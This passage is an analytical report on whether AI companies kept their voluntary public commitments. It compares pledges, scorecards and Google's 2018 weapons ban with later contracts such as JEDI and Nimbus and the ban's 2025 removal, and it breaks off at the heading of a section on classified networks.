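# Whether AI companies kept their published principles

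## What AI companies promised and how a promise can be checked

Since 2018, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been publishing statements of what they will and will not do with the technology. Google issued AI principles that year, and OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, issued a charter. Companies then published rules for customers, followed by joint pledges to governments and long technical policies on dangerous capabilities. For most of that time, no law required them to publish any of these documents, and they decided for themselves how to interpret them and when to change them.

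Many of the promises later came under pressure when armies wanted to buy the models, rivals launched first, and some staff objected and left. The companies' responses are the best evidence of how far anyone can rely on a voluntary promise instead of a rule.

Much of what companies publish is too vague to check. Here, a commitment means a company's public statement about what it will or will not do with AI that is specific enough to compare with its later conduct.

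### The documents

Value statements are the least specific kind of promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles for the company. Under "universal prosperity" he wrote: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." It is hard to think of a decision that would contradict this. The same text includes one promise that an outsider could check, to "be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

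A ban on certain applications is much narrower. In its 2018 principles, Google wrote that "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas" and listed the areas, including weapons.

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a company's AI. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes rules under the heading "Do Not Violate Applicable Laws or Engage in Illegal Activity". Such rules bind the customer first, but they become a test of the company when a customer wants to break one and the company has to choose between the rule and the sale. Any check must also take the policy's exceptions into account. A version that predates November 2026 allowed Anthropic to sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided it judged the safeguards adequate. A looser government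 contract is therefore not by itself a breach.

In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the promise "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", which anyone can check against the reports' publication dates.

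A charter describes the purpose of the whole organisation. OpenAI's charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

Companies have also signed pledges together, notably at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. One of the eight White House commitments concerns protecting a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls this "model weight security".

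Over eight years the documents became longer and more technical, and some became connected to law. The charter and Google's principles date from 2018. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the first companies signed the White House pledge. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy, a complete rewrite that changed the company's earlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Altman's principles followed in April. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Voluntary frameworks had earlier served as a foundation for the Californian, New York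 and European rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

### Checking a promise

Checking a promise starts with its exact wording on a given date, because companies often edit these texts. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Anthropic (2026) keeps the older versions on a page of updates, with reasons for most of the changes and, for several versions, a copy that marks every edit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) is still online, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it. ConductAtlas, a site that archives versions of company policies, reports that another usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, so anyone judging a decision made that October needs the previous version.

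Where a company keeps no archive, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have old snapshots of its pages, and some small edits can be found only that way. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo used it to spot-check OpenAI's website and found that the label on a 2023 post had changed from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

It is sometimes unclear which document is in force. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's charter with Altman's principles and reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Altman neither repeats nor withdraws the promise to step aside, and he does not mention the charter. A reasonable rule is that a promise stands until the company removes it or expressly replaces it, because otherwise a company could escape a promise too easily by leaving it out of a newer document.

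After establishing a promise's exact wording, the checker looks for a later decision that it covers, such as a contract or a launch, and asks whether keeping the promise would have lost the company money, time, a customer or political favour. Most of the time, a company loses none of these by keeping a promise. A company that promised to stay out of a market where nobody has offered it business has kept its promise, but the checker learns little from that.

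The case then gets one of five outcomes:

- **Kept under test**: the company faced a costly test and did what it had promised.
- **Untested**: no decision has yet made the commitment costly, so compliance shows little.
- **Reinterpreted**: the wording stayed, and the company read it so that the disputed act was allowed.
- **Amended**: the company changed or removed the commitment before or instead of breaching it.
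- **Breached**: the company acted against wording that was still in force.

The label "amended" is for cases like OpenAI's published revision of its safety framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A later launch without a check for this risk would break no promise, but it would be odd to say that OpenAI had kept the old one.

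An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates the steps. On 1 March 2024 Larkfield publishes this sentence: "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has finished testing it for help with biological weapons." On 12 May 2025 it opens a new model to 40,000 paying subscribers, while the laboratory still has three weeks of tests to run.

Archived copies of the promise from March 2024 and launch day match, so the wording is settled. The promise appears to cover the launch. The launch also tested the promise under pressure, because a rival had launched four days earlier and Larkfield would owe a hospital chain a penalty for any delivery after 15 May. Larkfield says that subscribers received a "preview" and that "release" means general availability. Because the company kept the wording but interpreted it to permit the launch, the outcome is classified as "reinterpreted".

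It is a close call, though. If Larkfield had described its previous subscriber-only launch as a "release", the wording could not support the new reading, and the promise would count as breached. If Larkfield had waited the three weeks and paid the penalty, it would have kept the promise under test. The promise would remain untested if the laboratory had finished in April, before anyone was in a hurry. If Larkfield had changed "will not" to "aim not to" on 9 May, the promise would count as amended. The same edit on 20 May would have come too late, because the launch took place under the old text.

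### Features that might matter

Some promises may hold better than others because of how the company wrote them, so six features are worth recording for each case. The most obvious is specificity. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. That is a tiny breach by the definitions above, and it was visible only because the policy contained a deadline. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. OpenAI's charter is only partly specific. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for helping a rival, but it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names nobody to judge whether a rival is "value-aligned".

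The second feature is a named decision-maker. Anthropic assigns its policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation" and reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. This tells outsiders who interpreted the policy, but the officer is an employee and shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive.

External review is supposed to correct for this by having people the company does not employ, with access to non-public evidence, examine its compliance. Google offered little of this in 2018. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how the company would be held accountable for following its principles. Anthropic now promises that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but not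 whether the results were good. It must also give outside reviewers a nearly complete risk report when the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge.

The rules for changing a promise matter because a company that can easily amend a promise can do so instead of breaking it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new version and a log of the differences no later than the day it takes effect, so the public can see every change but may get no advance warning.

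A company that drops a promise altogether may lose customers or staff who chose it because of that promise. Companies can reduce these losses in advance by wording their promises less strictly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one would not break a commitment. Anthropic did, however, commit to grading its own progress publicly.

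The last feature is legal force, meaning whether a court or regulator can hold the company to its words. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with legal requirements in mind, while Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal duties that go beyond it in separate documents. These features tend to occur together, since a company that writes precise rules usually also names someone to run them. With only a handful of companies to compare, it will often be hard to tell which feature affected whether a promise was kept.

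### Ethics washing and decoupling

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation without constraining what it does. The legal scholar Bietti, in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), gives the example of companies that hire in-house moral philosophers and leave them little power over policy. She also warns against "ethics bashing", the opposite habit of dismissing all such work. A published principle is not by itself evidence of ethics washing. According to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, the difference depends on whether a company turns the principle into regular practice.

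A company's choice of words is only weak evidence of whether it kept its principles. Wilfley and her co-authors counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of "ethics" in 16 of them, against 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" in 2024 alone. These counts show which vocabulary OpenAI prefers, but not whether it acted ethically or safely.

Decoupling, the separation of an organisation's stated policy from its daily practice, is the more useful idea because it does not depend on proving bad faith. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate, and then let "a logic of confidence and good faith" replace inspection. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a head teacher who introduces a plan to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom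 to see whether teachers follow it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that when local units respond without firm-wide coordination, decoupling can be deliberate or can emerge unplanned. An outcome of "breached" therefore describes a company's conduct and makes no claim about its motive.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described a different gap, between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. An AI company might run every test it promised and learn nothing about the danger the tests were for. Comparing the company's promises with its conduct would not reveal this failure, because the company would have kept them.

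*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) compares published AI principles with the tools for putting them into practice. It covers 100 statements of principles from 29 countries, selected from more than 350 reports and websites, and 121 "implementations" from 14 countries, including 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines and 20 laws or regulations. Transparency was the most frequently cited principle, but most of the software dealt with fairness and bias. For transparency, Tidjon and Khomh found tools that help explain a model's output but none that trace how that output was produced. They found no tools for accountability or controllability.

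They listed four further gaps: a shortage of effective standards, training courses that teach what AI ethics is but rarely how to apply it, weak application of ethics in corporate governance, and no material on AGI. The last gap has narrowed since safety frameworks began to appear in 2023. The causes they named included a lack of metrics, the complexity of systems that learn from data, and teams made up mostly of technical people. They inferred these causes from documents and earlier literature, without observing any organisation at work. The study also doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises, since a company could have every tool on the list and still drop the principle when a large customer objected.

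### What case evidence cannot show

The cases that reach the public are a biased sample. Broken promises make the news, but a company that turns down a contract because of its principles may tell nobody, so any collection of cases will probably make the companies look worse than they are. There is also some bias in the other direction, because companies publicize some of their refusals and breaches that stay secret aren't counted.

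Secrecy also limits what outsiders can verify, even in cases that become public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines for the Pentagon's use of its models, including "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", but the company published only selected language from the contract. Tests of unreleased models are just as hard to see, and employees are often not free to talk. Ali and her colleagues contacted over 150 people for their study of ethics workers and got 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements.

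A vague promise cannot be breached, so a simple tally of breaches would put the companies that wrote the most precise rules at a disadvantage. Anthropic's three-day delay counts against it, for example, but no event could count against a promise of "an excellent life". Organisations may understand this disadvantage. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, a study of community policing in American law enforcement agencies, Desai (2026) argues that organisations sometimes avoid writing a formal policy even for things they already do, so that they stay free to stop.

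In Desai's data, agencies that already used the practice often were more likely to have a formal policy on it, which suggests that a written promise may reflect an existing habit rather than cause it. The same could be true of an AI company that promises not to build a product it never wanted to build. A company that gives up a large contract and cites its promise as the reason is less likely to have been planning to do so anyway. It could still have had other reasons, such as fear of a staff revolt, that outsiders rarely see.

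## Scorecards that compare many companies

Several groups have graded AI companies on their promises and safety practices, usually by listing questions and looking for public evidence on each. Two joint pledges are especially useful for this because many companies signed the same text, so outsiders can compare what each did next.

### The two joint pledges

Seven companies signed the White House pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

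The companies made eight commitments. They would have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. They would also publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

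The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text of the commitments, states that companies "intend" to keep them until regulation covers substantially the same issues. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that always trailed the leaders could have signed and had few obligations. These terms are looser than Biden's description in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he said, "These commitments are real, and they're concrete."

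The September signatories' version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) uses a different point of comparison, each company's own most advanced model. It also recognises that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI.

In May 2024, 16 companies made a second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. They included Mistral of France and Zhipu.ai of China (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). Their main promise was to publish a safety framework. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that tracks the pledge.

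### From a pledge to a percentage

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The pledge did not specify what would count as keeping it, so they split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, are whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

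Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. They used information gathered by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company had some control over its own score. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's ambiguous wording.

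OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. This is how its score adds up, next to the average for all 16 companies:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 2 | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | 92% |
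| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | **53%** |

OpenAI lost five points, for reasons that vary a lot in importance. The scorers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, which could matter a great deal. They also took off a point because OpenAI's usage policies listed forbidden uses but no appropriate ones. The system card for its o1 model discussed safety challenges but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

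The fifth point concerned helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers decided it covered what AI can do, not its limitations or impact. None of the 16 companies got this point. A more generous scorer could easily have given OpenAI 26 or 27.

Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%. Every indicator counts the same, so the commitment to public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects the total far more than the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, which has two. If the eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI would have 85%, the average would be 49%, and the ranking at the top would hardly change.

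The average score is 52% in the abstract of the paper's longer version, 54% in the abstract of the conference version, and 53.3% in the results sections of both. The 53.3% figure is the best one to use because it matches the companies' individual totals, which add up to 256 points out of 480.

The scores for model-weight security have a similar discrepancy. Both abstracts give an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, while the detailed scores give 23% and ten zeros. Palantir, a data-analysis company, accounts for the whole difference. The detailed scores give it full marks because, to the scorers' knowledge, it did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17% and leaving it out gives 18%, either of which is a better summary than 23%.

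### Early signatories and vague promises

The companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two-month head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was a better fit for the July signatories' existing business practices.

Being a large developer of advanced models seems to matter more to a company's score than signing early. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they have the six highest scores. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, which is below the September average.

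Part of the 34-percentage-point gap between forum members and other companies is circular, because membership itself earned points on two of the information-sharing indicators. Those two indicators account for at most 7 of the 34 points.

It is harder to tell whether companies kept precise promises better than vague ones, because the score on a vague promise depends mainly on how strict the scorers were. Twelve companies got the point for "advancing AI safety research" and eleven for "protecting children", because the scorers accepted constructive steps even from companies that also did something contradictory. Meta, for example, got the point for "protecting children" because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Only two companies got the point for "empowering trust and safety teams",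 which is just as vague, because the scorers wanted evidence that the team had resources or authority.

Results on the clearer promises vary just as much. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers. Both promises belong to the same commitment, and neither is hard to understand. Companies' incentives probably mattered more here than the precision of the promise, because describing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, while publishing its safety evaluations may not.

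### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies promised to follow them. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

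The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. They gave it to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance, who graded the domains closest to their expertise from A to F. The reviewers could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains to get an overall grade:

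| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

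The letter grades make some small gaps look large. A B- corresponds to 2.7 and a D- to 0.7, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Comparisons with the winter edition also need care because the institute added two indicators on current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

Anthropic had the best grade in five of the six domains, and OpenAI had the best in the sixth, risk assessment. The highest grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. Grades were lowest in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got above a D+ in that domain, and six got an F.

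Most of this is weak evidence of whether a company kept its word. DeepSeek, for example, signed neither joint pledge, so its F does not show that it broke one. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can reject that position without breaking any promise.

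The index includes some evidence about specific commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, including promises to pause development. That finding is much more useful than the overall grades for judging whether companies kept their promises.

### A promise with a deadline

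The Seoul pledge is easier to check, because a company either had published a safety framework by 10 February 2025 or had not. However, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that almost nobody checked whether companies were following such policies.

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for the Seoul pledge, The Midas Project reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The grades combine whether a company has a framework with how good that framework is. Even for companies that had published one, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, The Midas Project called the risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

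A framework can also contain large exceptions. Meta promised to protect against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide how much security is worth paying for.

More companies signed the pledge after the summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 published policies when 20 companies had signed.

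For Anthropic, the promise to publish a framework was **untested** because the company had published its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before the summit and only had to leave it online. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework nearly 16 months after the deadline. By the definitions used here, Z.ai **breached** the commitment. This is a little surprising, because writing a framework is easier than delaying a product or refusing a contract. The institute described Z.ai as deferring to Chinese government guidance, which may be why it saw no need for a framework of its own. The institute also gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and advised it to publish a full one.

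### How silence affects a score

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of what they had done. A company with excellent but secret security therefore scores zero, the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that publishing too much about how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. The 17% average is strong evidence that companies had published little about weight security, but only weak evidence about how secure the weights were.

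A zero for public reporting is more serious, because the companies promised to publish, but it does not always prove a breach. The scorers assessed each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model. They gave Microsoft no point for safety evaluations because its Phi-4 report had none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Microsoft could reply that the July 2023 wording applied only to models more powerful than the frontier of the time, and so never covered Phi-4.

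Some companies also got points for commitments that didn't apply to them. Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it made no models that produce them. Palantir got half of its 14 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9% for marking content, better than on any other commitment, so these points only partly explain the high overall average.

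The Future of Life Institute also cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that they are telling the truth. Companies so rarely disclose anything about how they protect model weights that the institute did not try to grade it.

Its survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, and the results suggest that answering it helped companies' grades. The five companies that replied took the top five places, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers. But companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them, or xAI's practices may have gotten worse. We can't tell from the grades which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to read a low grade as direct evidence of bad conduct.

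These scorecards also cannot show what the pledges changed. A company that was red-teaming its models before 2023 got the same point as one that started because of its White House pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they did differently because of it.

A study of a company's vocabulary is even less direct evidence of its conduct. Wilfley and colleagues, who counted words in OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025, also looked at how the company used "ethics". Of the 16 web articles that contained some form of the word, 11 used it only once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber contained the word. The word appeared in 17.2% of the 180 OpenAI research publications they searched, compared with 3.8% of the web articles. They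 suggest that academic readers expect some reference to ethics, and that outside co-authors may encourage it. They conclude that OpenAI engaged in "significant ethics washing".

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a company could protect children or reduce bias under the heading of "safety" and never use the word "ethics". Word counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's 2017 web articles, mostly as the term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Wilfley and her co-authors noticed that problem, but they did not compare any OpenAI promise with a later decision. They also did not compare OpenAI with another company, so it is unclear whether its vocabulary is unusual.

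### Graders, funders and replies

Wang and colleagues worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities. Bommasani had a Stanford fellowship and was involved in the European Union's codes of practice for AI, work that the paper describes as entirely unrelated. Klyman finished his part before taking a government job. The team published a reason for every score, so a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total.

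The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. It chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some have strong public views. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. On the institute's web page for the index, David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel less worried about catastrophic risk might have given higher grades for existential safety, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

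It is less clear who pays for the two nonprofits' scorecards. In the index's opening pages, the institute calls itself independent and lists no donors. The Midas Project named no funders when it announced its findings.

Companies have mostly responded by publishing their own accounts. Eight of the 16 White House signatories had described how they were meeting the pledge. The most useful account was Anthropic's page, which lists each of its commitments next to the actions it had taken. Several others were general statements without evidence. A year after the seven July signatories signed, MIT Technology Review asked them how they were meeting the pledge, and all but Inflection replied.

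Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public, because the pledge has a separate commitment on public reporting. Meta **reinterpreted** the commitment in making this claim, although it earned three of the four points on other grounds.

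## Google's weapons pledge from 2018 to 2026

A scorecard assesses a company on one date, so it can miss how a promise holds up over several years of contracts. Google published its promise not to make AI for weapons in June 2018 and deleted it in February 2025. This section follows the promise from the dispute that led to it through the deals Google signed after deleting it.

### Project Maven

The pledge grew out of a staff revolt over Google's partnership in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting work.

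*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. The exact numbers are uncertain. TechSpot reports more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports roughly 4,000 signatures.

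Google decided not to renew the contract but let the existing work continue until the contract ended, which was less than the petition's signers had asked for. A few days later, the company published its AI principles.

This report does not count Maven as a pledge kept or broken, because Google had no weapons pledge when its leaders gave up the military work. They gave it up because staff objected, and then wrote a rule that fitted what they had just done. Some of the police agencies Desai describes seem to have written their rules the same way.

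### The four bans

Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". After seven general objectives, the company listed four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

| What Google would not pursue | Room the wording left |
|---|---|
| "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm" | Google could go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks |
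| "Weapons or other technologies" if their "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | A general-purpose tool has no single principal purpose, and "directly" may exclude software that finds a target for someone else to attack |
| "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Google named no treaty or body that would settle which norms count |
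| "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | The ban concerns a technology's purpose, not what a customer does with it |

It is unclear whether the second ban would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself, and several people make decisions between the label and a strike. A critic could answer that "implementation" includes how a customer uses a tool, so the ban would apply to an ordinary image classifier once an army builds it into a weapon. Both readings are reasonable, and Google appointed no one outside the company to decide between them.

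The principles allowed Google to work with armed forces. Google wrote that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. For technologies with many uses, it would consider whether a product was unique or generally available, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Standard products sold to an army were therefore easier to justify under the principles than custom ones.

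Google also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", but it gave no procedure for making changes, such as a notice period or a board vote.

### Decisions while the bans stood

The first large test came within months. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have.

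*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a former research scientist at Google's main AI lab, attributes Google's withdrawal from bidding for JEDI to the principles alone. The case is weaker than that, because Google lacked certifications and may not have qualified for the contract, so it gave up less by withdrawing. It also lost only a chance of winning. But the contract was very large, and Google cited the principles when it withdrew, so JEDI counts as **kept under test**.

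In 2021 Google and Amazon Web Services signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting off their services or denying them to particular government entities. To keep its pledge not to deploy AI for certain kinds of surveillance, Google needed some way to stop a customer who started doing it, and it gave up the most obvious one when it signed the contract.

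Google has said that the work is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But training materials leaked to The Intercept in 2022 showed that Israeli state departments, including the Ministry of Defense, could use Google Cloud's full set of AI tools, including face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which estimates people's attitudes or emotions.

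Breese also writes that the ministry has used such tools to identify and watch Palestinians, citing The New York Times and the Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group. This allegation is the most serious and the hardest to check from outside. The leak is good evidence of which tools the ministry could use, but it does not establish how the ministry used them.

In October 2025, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on a second leak, that Google and Amazon had also agreed, as part of the deal, to alert the Israeli government through a secret code if law enforcement anywhere ordered them to hand over its data. The weapons pledge did not cover this agreement, but the report suggests that the two companies accepted unusual terms to win the contract.

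The four bans were still on Google's principles page in April 2024, so they were in force for the first three years of Nimbus. The best label is **reinterpreted**, because Google kept the wording of the bans but treated general cloud services as outside them. Proof that the ministry had used Google's AI under this contract for abusive surveillance would probably change the label to **breached**, though Google could still dispute which norms are "internationally accepted".

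### The removal in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the four bans. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, noted that the accompanying blog post did not mention the old promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote the post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI within "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

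Hassabis gave a fuller explanation ten days later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that large language models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. He said of the change in general, "Our values and our intent has not changed."

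The argument about availability is partly persuasive. When only a few companies had a technology, one company's refusal could keep it from an army, but by 2025 that was much less true. Google had already listed general availability as something to consider in its 2018 text. But Hassabis also said that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models had become a commodity. Neither argument explains why Google had to drop the surveillance ban, since a company can help a democracy defend itself against cyberattacks without offering surveillance that violates accepted norms.

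The timing suggests another motive. Google made the change about two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. In an interview quoted by Turner, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said he had no inside information but speculated that the company feared the new administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons.

In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC complained that Google had replaced its bans with imprecise language, and urged it to honour the earlier commitments. Google had no formal duty to do so, because it had written the promise itself and could delete it without anyone else's agreement. This report classifies the outcome as **amended**.

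### An agreement for classified networks

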